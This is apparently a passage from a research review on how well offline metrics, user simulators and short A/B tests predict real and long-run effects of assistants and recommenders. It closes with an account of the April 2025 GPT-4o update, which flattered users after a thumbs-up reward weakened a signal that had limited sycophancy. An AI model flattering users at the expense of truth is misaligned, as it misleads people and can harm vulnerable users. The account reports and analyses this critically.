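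Booking.com offered several explanations for the weak correlation. Old and new models often agree, so few customers see any change. In an example from the slides, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but adds new ones in another 5% of cases, so the two differ in only about 15% of cases. A model can also get better at a proxy such as clicks without selling more rooms, or make predictions so accurate that customers find them unsettling. Noise in the business metrics would have weakened the correlation further. A team that refines an already good assistant faces all of these problems.

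Offline metrics predicted online results much better in Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models using interleaving, which merges both models' results into one list for the same customer and can detect much smaller differences than an A/B test. In 101 pairs, customers bought significantly more of the products ranked highly by one model than by the other. The best offline metrics correctly predicted the winning model in 97% of those pairs.

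These metrics gave a model credit for ranking purchased products near the top, so they measured almost the same thing as the online test. When the researchers used estimated purchase probabilities instead of real purchases, agreement fell to between 66% and 78%. Few offline scores for assistants are as closely related to the result they are supposed to predict as the metrics based on real purchases were.

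Evidence on recommender systems lies between these cases. *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the "weak or missing correlation" between offline and online comparisons an open challenge. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They found that offline metrics and online performance were correlated, but that further offline gains brought smaller and smaller online gains.

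A company can also run an experiment to find out which offline metric to trust. Wilm and Normann (2025) did this at the online retailer OTTO in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*. They used a single model to serve several test groups at once, each with different offline scores, and found which scores were associated with more clicks, purchases and units sold.

### How Meta turns replies into a prediction

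The most thorough published test for a general chat assistant is probably the September 2026 study by Li and colleagues at Meta, who try to predict how a new version will change user engagement over a seven-day A/B test.

The team trained a language model classifier on logged conversations. Given a conversation and the assistant's latest reply, it estimates how likely the user is to start a new session within six hours of the current one ending.

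The team then uses the classifier to score new versions on a fixed suite of 4,832 cases from real conversations. An LLM judge helps decide where to cut each conversation by identifying the turn where a better reply would matter most, for example because the assistant has to clear up an ambiguity or recover from a mistake. The team removes the original reply and generates one from the candidate version and one from the control. The *raw score* is the candidate's average classifier score minus the control's.

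A *calibration map* converts the raw score into a predicted change in engagement:

predicted change = *d* × (β₁ × raw score + β₂ × tier + β₃ × *z*₃ + β₄ × *z*₄)

Here *d* adjusts for the length of the A/B test, and *tier* records whether the candidate's capability class is higher than, lower than or the same as the control's. Li and colleagues do not disclose the weights β or identify *z*₃ and *z*₄, although their supplement mentions formatting density and output length. They chose this formula, which gives the *composite* score, from 32 options by how well each fitted earlier experiments, and then froze it.

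The team uses the composite to predict a rise or fall only when its 95% interval excludes zero. They compute that interval by resampling the test cases 10,000 times, which measures how much the score depends on which cases happen to be in the suite.

### What happened in later A/B tests

The study covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. Of these, 286 come from a period that includes the experiments used to develop the formula. Predicted and actual changes correlate at 0.96 in this group, but that mostly reflects how well the formula fits data it was partly built on. The experiments that ran after the freeze, with 90 comparisons in a first batch and 113 in a second, test how well the formula predicts new results.

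To summarise the results, Li and colleagues use *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of predictions that the A/B test confirmed with a significant effect in the same direction. *Recall* is the share of significant A/B results that the score had correctly predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + significant A/B results)

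In the batch of 113 comparisons, the composite made 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 77.3%. The A/B tests found 68 significant effects, so recall was 58/68 = 85.3%, and F1 was 81.1%. The A/B test was inconclusive for the other 17 predictions, so the composite never predicted a rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse.

The raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. Choosing directions at random would have given an F1 of 41.0% on the 286 earlier comparisons.

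The table splits the batch of 113 by whether the candidate and the control belonged to the same capability tier.

| Comparisons | Score | Predictions | Correct | Wrong direction | Significant A/B results | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 | 35 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 63.0% |
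| Same tier (78) | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 66.7% |

Almost all of the composite's advantage comes from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score was nearly always backwards.

### What the tier label did

In the earlier data, 57 of the raw score's 64 predictions about models from different tiers were correct. But in the eight comparisons where it indicated the largest gains, six of its seven predictions were in the wrong direction. After the freeze, it often indicated gains that large. In all 22 comparisons between tiers in the batch of 90, the classifier predicted higher engagement, but engagement fell significantly.

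The tier term in the calibration map shifted each of these predictions by the same amount, enough to reverse it. A rule that used only the tier label, with the composite's margin of error, would have been right in all 22 cases and had an F1 of 97.8%, against 77.2% for the full composite. The composite scored lower because it also made 12 predictions about models from the same tier, and the A/B tests confirmed none of them.

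The team knew each model's tier before scoring any replies, so these successes are little evidence of whether scoring replies is useful. But they illustrate Schultzberg's warning that a relationship learned from past changes may not hold for the next ones. A team relying on the raw score's earlier record would have favoured versions that users engaged with less.

The classifier did contribute in other data. Li and colleagues refitted simpler formulas to earlier experiments and tested them on 84 held-out comparisons. The tier label alone had an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, the two together 77.7%, and the full composite 87.3%.

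Meta uses the composite mainly to choose which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) and system prompts to A/B test. Most of those comparisons are within one tier, where the composite beat the raw score by 3.7 points in the batch of 113. When the researchers resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so they do not regard it as established. The composite's own F1 within a tier ranged from 5% to 89%, because a few experiments supply most of the comparisons.

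Even so, the score may help a team choose which A/B tests to run first. The two later batches together contain 146 comparisons within a tier, and 34 of them (23%) showed significant effects in A/B tests. The composite predicted an effect in 54 comparisons, and the A/B tests confirmed 25 of those predictions (46%). A team that ran those 54 tests first would have found significant effects about twice as often as one that chose at random. The raw score did almost as well, with 23 of 50 predictions confirmed.

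The same programme already used five other offline evaluators, some based on LLM judges and others on rules. On 157 comparisons, their F1 scores ranged from 0% to 46.7%, while the calibrated classifier reached 72.4%. Li and colleagues had to read the results for two of the five from screenshots, so those two scores are approximate. Most of the gap again came from calibration. The raw classifier reached 55.0%, and its lead over the best of the five could have been chance. Nobody tested the other evaluators with a tier label added.

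The researchers made each prediction before its A/B test began, but they chose how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. Because the weights are secret, outsiders can't check the formula or try it on another assistant. The study also covers only candidates that got an A/B test, so it can't show how many good candidates a low score would have kept out of testing.

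Li and colleagues stress that engagement is not the same as user welfare, since a user who returns within six hours may or may not have found the assistant useful. They recommend using the score to decide what to test, but advise against using it to decide what to launch.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In Meta's main test, each version wrote one reply per case. Li and colleagues also let the conversation continue, with a language model playing the user, and averaged the classifier's scores over the turns. They ran this on 1,000 selected cases and checked the results against 130 A/B comparisons. They counted correct predictions by a slightly different rule, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

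| Simulated user turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 68.2% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 76.2% |

Three or four turns worked best. Longer conversations seemed a better use of money than more cases. With three simulated turns, 250 cases reached 79.8% and required a fifth as much scoring as 5,000 cases with no simulated turns, which reached 77.6%.

But the team picked the best number of turns on the same comparisons it used to measure the benefit. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so there may be no benefit. Simulated turns also did not fix the raw score's problem with tiers. In the batch of 90, the raw score with simulated turns on the same 1,000 cases yielded 25 predictions. None were right, and seven were in the wrong direction.

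In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether simulated users resemble real ones. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests while a language model plays the customer. In their study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

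The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and to change approach politely when the agent made a mistake, where a person might complain. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one simulator about these differences in its prompt made some behaviours more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

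Changing the simulator can shift an offline score more than a typical update to the assistant does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between two releases could mistake such a gain for an improvement in the assistant.

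Seshadri and colleagues also had people in four countries attempt 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of the difference between simulated and real results may be regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group.

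Participants in both studies were playing a role, so they had no real reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator part of a real conversation, asked it for the customer's next message, and had another model classify both the simulated and real messages.

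The simulated customers were similar to the real customers who eventually bought. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and the simulated customers spent nearly twice as much time weighing the offer. Adding an instruction that they could lose interest made the simulated customers more reluctant in general, but they then showed less interest than the real customers who went on to buy.

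Simulated turns may still have helped at Meta. As with LLM judges, a bias that affects both versions equally has little effect on the comparison. The comparison is less reliable when one version depends more on the user's patience. Suppose version A asks three clarifying questions and then solves 90% of problems, while version B answers at once and solves 70%. Simulated users answer every question, so A wins by 20 points. If 30% of real users leave during the questions, A solves only 0.7 × 90% = 63% and loses. Longer simulated conversations have more turns at which a real person might have left, which could be one reason eight turns did worse than three at Meta.

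Better user simulators may narrow the gap between offline scores and A/B results. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected people's conversations with shopping assistants, some of which were deliberately made bad. Simulators built from such conversations reacted more realistically to an unfamiliar assistant than one that relied on a prompt, although none was fully realistic.

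### Simulating whole A/B tests at Amazon

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested whether simulated customers could reproduce the results of finished experiments. They took 67 comparisons from marketing tests at a large online retailer, in which customers had seen different text, images or layouts. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on the profile of a real participant, showed them both versions and recorded whether they would click.

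The simulation agreed with the real test on which version was better 70% of the time, but Hut and Masoero conclude that there is no clear evidence it could tell good changes from bad ones. Most of the real effects were small, and they estimate that two runs of the same real experiment would agree only 69% of the time. Always predicting that the new version was better would have been right in 57% of cases, and the simulation tended to favor the new version.

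They also classified each simulated and real result as launch, reject or undecided. The simulated and real decisions matched 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The simulated effects were usually far too large. On the Upworthy headlines, by contrast, a language model had shown less than half of the human effect.

To correct the exaggeration, Hut and Masoero compared simulated clicks with each customer's real behaviour before the experiment. In 16 experiments, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. But when most true effects are close to zero, shrinking every prediction can greatly reduce the error without making a method any better at picking the winner.

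### Nubank's eleven card-delivery agents

The bank Nubank reports a much more favourable result for customer support. Gupta and colleagues built an agent for customers asking where their new card is, and tested successive versions, V0 to V10, on real customers. LLM judges checked the agent's conversations offline for specific failures, such as not looking up the delivery data or leaving the problem unresolved. For each version, the researchers plotted the change from V0 in average failure rate against the change from V0 in customer satisfaction.

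Versions with fewer failures had more satisfied customers. V8 and V10 lowered the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the transactional net promoter score by about 37 points. V6 barely improved offline performance or customer satisfaction. The self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points over the project. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their offline evaluation "reliably predicts production impact".

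Eleven versions is a small sample for that claim. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no figure. A correlation of 0.8 across eleven independent versions would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.95. These versions are not independent, because each built on earlier ones and the team designed its changes to fix failures that the judges had found.

V0 was also a weak starting point. It could search help articles and transfer customers to staff, but unlike later versions, it couldn't track a card or order a replacement. Almost any sensible evaluator or waiting customer would prefer an agent that can send a new card, so the prediction was easy, as with Meta's comparisons between tiers. Separating two versions with the same tools is harder, and the paper offers less evidence on whether the judges can do it. In one such comparison, an agent built on GPT-5 had fewer failures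 than one built on GPT-4.1 on every measure except conciseness, and it also did better with customers.

The team also used the judges' scores to screen out versions early, so it had few chances to learn whether a low-scoring version would have done well.

Nubank used the same method for four other agents. All the gains below are in percentage points.

| Agent | Self-service rate | Satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human staff |
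|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

Satisfaction rose in all five cases, which is good evidence that the method helps teams build better agents. It is weaker evidence that the size of an offline gain predicts the size of the online one. The debt agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15.0 and 11.3 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges used different criteria for each agent, so a point of improvement may not mean the same thing for both. Even so, a team could not have used one agent's results to forecast the other's.

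The small drop in self-service for product explanations came from failed requests to the language model. Offline tests of what an agent writes do not measure whether it will respond at all. Speed matters too. Booking.com found that making its pages about 30% slower reduced conversions, the share of visitors who book, by around 0.5%.

Part of the rise in satisfaction could come from transferring difficult customers to staff, since Nubank surveys customers of the AI and of human staff separately. One improvement to the card agent was to detect frustration and transfer the customer early. But this cannot explain the overall result for card delivery, because the agent handled far more customers without help. It is a more plausible explanation for debt management, where satisfaction rose by 40 points and self-service hardly changed. A company could find out by comparing satisfaction among everyone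 who contacted support in each arm, whether the AI or staff helped them.

### Which results get published

Most of this evidence comes from companies evaluating their own tools, and a team whose offline score proved useless has little reason to write a paper about it. With samples as small as Nubank's, chance alone would produce some apparent successes. If forty companies each tested a score with no relation to A/B results on eleven independent versions, on average one would find a correlation of at least 0.6 in the right direction.

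Hut and Masoero's study is an exception because it reports that a company's simulator was not ready to guide launches, though it also presents methods for improving the simulator. Other companies' failures may appear only as details in reports of success, as with the Meta social chatbot that won on its offline score but then lowered engagement.

Meta's comparison of evaluators includes scores that probably would not have had papers of their own, which is rare. Besides the composite, it covered five evaluators that teams were already consulting. On the 157 shared comparisons, the best three of these had a precision of about 45%, so more than half of the effects they predicted were not significant in the A/B test. One of the five made no correct predictions. An ordinary company's evaluators may be more like these five than like the composite, which took hundreds of past A/B comparisons and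 a classifier trained on the behaviour Meta wanted to predict.

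## Do short A/B tests predict long-run effects?

A company that could predict every A/B result from offline scores would still know only how users behave in the first days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms such as Netflix, Pinterest and Meta, agreed on at a workshop. Tests typically last between three days and three months, but platforms care about quarterly or annual results, so they usually run a short test and extrapolate.

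### Why effects change over time

Some effects shrink as the novelty wears off or users tire of a feature. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Other effects grow because users need time to learn. *Inside ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with Turley, says people's use of ChatGPT rises months after they join because learning to delegate tasks takes time. There was no comparison group, and the rise also reflects new features such as search.

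Habits form slowly too. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, then

effect after *t* days = long-run effect × (1 − 0.5^(*t*/30))

Only 15% of the effect has appeared after 7 days, and 87.5% has appeared after 90 days. Detecting the effect at day 7 would require about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

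Users may also put off deciding whether to leave until something prompts them, such as a subscription renewal. If subscriptions renew every 30 days, fewer than a quarter of subscribers face a renewal during a one-week test. Analysts should keep people who leave in the data and count them as users with no activity. Otherwise, a version that drives away its least satisfied users will appear to have made the average user happier.

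Short tests also overrepresent heavy users. Suppose 200 people use an assistant daily and 800 use it once a month. A one-week test will include all 200 daily users but only about 187 of the monthly users. If a change raises a satisfaction score by 2 points for daily users and lowers it by 1 point for monthly users, the test will show an average gain of 0.55 points, although the average across all 1,000 users is a loss of 0.4.

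### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out a method, first published in 2019, for predicting long-run effects from several short-run measures at once. Analysts need two sets of data: an experiment that recorded only short-run measures, and past records of people whose long-run outcome is known. From the past records they estimate

μ(*s*, *x*) = average long-run outcome of people with short-run measures *s* and earlier characteristics *x*

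This prediction is the *surrogate index*. They calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and then

estimated long-run effect = average μ in the treatment arm − average μ in the control arm

Suppose a company wants to predict what share of users will still be using its assistant in six months. From past data, it builds an index that estimates a user's chance of staying, in per cent, as 10 + 5 × (active days in the first week) + 20 × (1 if the user solved a problem that week, 0 if not). In a one-week test, control users average 3.0 active days and 50% solve a problem, so the predicted share who stay is 10 + 15 + 10 = 35%. Users of the new version average 3.2 days and 55% solve a problem, which gives 10 + 16 + 11 = 37%. The estimated long-run effect is a gain of 2 percentage points.

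The estimate is valid under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, once the analysis accounts for *x*, nothing affects both which version people get and how they would do. Random assignment guarantees this. If the company let users opt in to the new version, keen users would choose it, and they might have averaged 3.2 active days even with the old one.

*Surrogacy* is Prentice's independence condition from medicine, applied to the whole set of short-run measures. It would fail if, for example, the new version made subtle mistakes that users discovered only after several weeks, and this lowered their chance of staying by 3 points whatever they did in the first week. Then 34% would stay instead of the predicted 37%, and the predicted gain of 2 points would actually be a loss of 1 point.

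Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the short-run measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden traits can affect both short-run and long-run behaviour, as heavy use did in the Office 365 example. If an extra active day itself raises the chance of staying by 1 point, and the other 4 points reflect the kind of people who are active, the new version's gain is 1.2 points. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

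*Comparability*, which simulated A/B tests also need, means that the relationship in the past data still holds in the experiment. A new competitor could change that relationship by making active users easier to lure away, and the company could change it too. One workshop participant described a team that learns that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict engagement on day 60 as it did before.

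Adding measures can make surrogacy more plausible. In an example from Athey and colleagues, an index based on clicks and fitted to data on informative advertisements overrates a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks but no buyers. Including time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who fall for clickbait soon leave.

They tested the method on a randomised trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised participants' average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They built the index without Riverside's long-run results, using data on 13,725 people in three other places.

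| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year effect, while extending the early effect would have given an estimate nearly twice as large. With only one quarter, the index gave far too low an estimate. People in the programme still did better than others with the same one-quarter measures, so the surrogacy assumption failed.

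Comparability failed a statistical test even with six quarters of data. Riverside's participants had slightly lower long-run employment than similar people elsewhere. The estimate was still good, perhaps because an error of the same size in both arms cancels out, but six quarters of data could not have guaranteed that. Without assuming surrogacy, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

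### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often a surrogate index leads to the same decision as a longer test. They used 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment arms. The long-run outcome was a metric averaged over the 63 days after users entered the test. They predicted it from the same metric's values on the first 14 days, an approach they call an *auto-surrogate*.

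They classified each effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, and reported that the index and the full test agreed about 95% of the time. Most effects were not significant, so high agreement was fairly easy to reach. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms and the full test in about 79%, so the two disagreed in at least about 7.5% of arms, and the true agreement may be slightly lower than reported.

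Of the changes the index would have launched, 79% had a significant gain at 63 days and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Its main weakness was missed improvements, since it would have launched only 65% of the changes that had a significant gain at 63 days.

Netflix can partly make up for these misses by running more tests. At 65% recall, finding the same number of improvements takes about 1.54 times as many tests (1/0.65), and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let Netflix run up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably worth it, assuming that additional tests cost little and that teams have enough good ideas to test.

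Some of the agreement is automatic, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both estimates come from the same users. Two months is also short for a service that people use for years. If effects on daily use grow as slowly as they do on social media, about a quarter of the long-run effect will not have appeared by day 63.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two were indistinguishable. A targeting policy based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

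### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company can use its past experiments to learn which short-run metrics move with the long-run metric when it makes a change. But metrics measured on the same users share chance errors, as at Zalando, and these errors can make the metrics appear related. To show how strong this false relationship can be, Sigerson and colleagues suggest shuffling users between arms at random, which removes any real effect, and plotting the differences that remain. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the short-run metric in one half and the long-run metric in the other, so that the errors are unrelated.

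Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google take a different approach in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. After removing the noise from past experiments, they rate a proxy by how well its *measured* effect in a new test would track the *true* long-run effect:

proxy quality = correlation between true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose the true effect on "problems still solved after a week" has a correlation of 0.9 with the long-run effect, but in a small test the noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects (a noise ratio of 8). The quality of this proxy is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. Thumbs-up ratings have a correlation of only 0.5, but their noise ratio is 0.5, so their quality is 0.41 and they are the better proxy. With 16 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.5 for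 solved problems and 0.03 for ratings. The qualities become 0.73 and 0.49, so solved problems are now the better proxy.

The researchers applied the method to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, most with millions of users. They combined three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction, weighting them according to the size of the test. On held-out experiments, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric.

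This is an improvement, but 0.30 is a weak correlation. Under the researchers' model, the chance that the proxy and the true long-run effect have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 60%

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The proxy's accuracy figure covers all experiments, including the many whose true effect is close to zero, so the proxy should do better on large effects. But even a team with millions of users, hundreds of past experiments and carefully chosen metrics can know little about the long-run effect of a typical small change.

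### When the early result points the wrong way

Showing more ads on a search page usually brings in more money at first. In an invented example, a search engine shows more ads and immediately gets 6% more ad clicks. Over the following months, users learn that the ads are rarely worth clicking and become 8% less likely to click them. Total ad clicks are then 1.06 × 0.92 ≈ 0.975 times the original number, or about 2.5% fewer than before the change.

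Google wanted to measure this learning, which it calls *ads blindness*. Running an A/B test for longer didn't work, because seasons and other updates changed the direct effect of the ads by more than the size of the learning effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions.

The first is a *post-period*, in which Google gives both arms the same ads after several months. Any remaining difference in how often people click must come from what they experienced earlier. The team can't measure this difference until the test is over.

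The second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. One group sees the changed ads every day for months. Each day, Google also shows the changed ads to a new random sample of people who have almost always seen the normal ones. Both groups see the changed ads that day, so a difference in clicks reflects the first group's longer experience with them.

In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along roughly exponential curves. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. Google used these results to build a launch metric that predicts long-run effects from short-run ones. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited both users and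 the business.

The model rests on few data points because each required a study of about three months, and it did not cover changes to the page's design. The team could follow people for months only if they kept the same browser cookie, and those people may have been unusual. The team argued that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicted the results so reliably.

Facebook saw a similar pattern when it began sending users only relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users initially spent less time on Facebook than the control group but spent more after a year, possibly because people pay more attention to notifications when fewer of them are irrelevant. A company that used time spent as its launch metric would have rejected the change after a two-week test.

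Sigerson and colleagues describe two other reversals in tests of content quality:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as its clickbait detector, from its ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | More watch time than the holdout group after three months |

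Most workshop participants thought reversals were rare, and overrepresented in the literature because they make better stories. Microsoft, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction. But there is little systematic evidence. Companies tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they rarely find out whether those results would have reversed.

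The exceptions are rare but important for assistants. Participants named changes to content quality as one of the three main cases where effects reverse, and many updates to an assistant change the quality of its answers. Netflix's results come from adjustments to personalisation, so they may be weak evidence about an assistant that becomes more pleasant and less accurate.

### How long do tests of assistants run?

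Published A/B tests of widely used assistants usually last days rather than months. Two Meta studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Nie and colleagues, measured results after seven days. *SkillChain* (2026) tested a shopping assistant, and its longest-term outcome was whether users returned within a week. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes a two-month test of a customer-service chatbot with 44,000 consumers, but describes its estimates as short-run effects.

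Longer studies address somewhat different questions. *MemUse* (2026) followed people for four months as they talked to chatbots with different kinds of memory. Each user switched between versions across sessions, so the study cannot show the effect of using one version for months. Sessions fell from 13.4 to 10.3 per user per month, while their average length rose from 152 to 245 words. The researchers interpret this as deepening engagement, but the study also set a target of 2,000 words a month, and users with fewer sessions have to write more in each one to meet it.

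*Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave some patients access to a medical chatbot for a month in the summer of 2025, then tracked their use of outpatient care from October to December. This design can detect lasting effects of brief use, which most A/B tests miss, but it does not measure the effect of six months of use.

A short test can greatly overestimate the effect of everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people on a chatbot platform built for the experiment. After four weeks of use, some were randomly assigned for eight weeks to a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate test at the end, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as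 much. The two tests differed in openness and intensity as well as length, so length alone does not explain the gap.

Persson and colleagues point out that companies face an additional problem when they simulate their A/B tests, because the simulated response must predict the short-run human response, which must in turn predict the long-run outcome.

### What a three-month goal would require

Turley's goal for ChatGPT is for more people to come back after three months. To test whether an update helps, OpenAI could keep a random group of users on the old version. Such a *holdout* can last much longer than three months. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook keeps some users out of its experiments to measure the experiments' combined long-term impact. The paper's nine-year study uses a group that went without ads.

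If 40% of users return after three months, a holdout would need about 154,000 users per arm to detect a difference of 0.5 percentage points with 80% power, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The larger obstacles are maintaining an old model, delaying improvements for the people in the holdout and waiting for the answer.

During that wait, the company will probably replace the new version as well. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, or one every 73 days on average. If the treatment group gets each update, the test measures the combined effect of the whole series. If the company instead freezes both versions for 90 days, it can compare them cleanly, but it may no longer offer either one to anyone outside the test.

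When a new version replaces the ones being tested, the switch can serve as a post-period like Google's. Suppose half of a test group uses version A for eight weeks and half uses version B, and then everyone moves to version C. If fewer of B's former users than of A's are still active a month later, B did lasting damage, perhaps by teaching people not to trust the assistant. The comparison measures only effects that persist after the switch, so it would not show, for example, whether people would have grown tired of B with longer use.

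The result would come too late to help decide whether to launch B, but the company could use it to check whether B's first-week metrics had predicted the right direction. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few such long tests valuable for checking a surrogate. Building a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long tests as the index has measures. At five updates a year, an index with ten measures would take two years, and by then the early tests would describe models quite unlike the current one.

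## Why did OpenAI's tests approve the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in both offline evaluations and an A/B test. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that the company left out.

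### From many candidates to a rollback

OpenAI engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways. They gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH, and one member said it felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the test had responded well.

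The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

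The rollback restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH, the April update, was the default for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of a pattern that lasted for months. It is also unclear from the cases how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

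### How training made the model flatter people

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose training combines two scores, with a weight *w* on predicted thumbs-up ratings:

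reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs-up score

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs-up score | Reward at *w* = 20% | Reward at *w* = 24% | Reward at *w* = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.736 |
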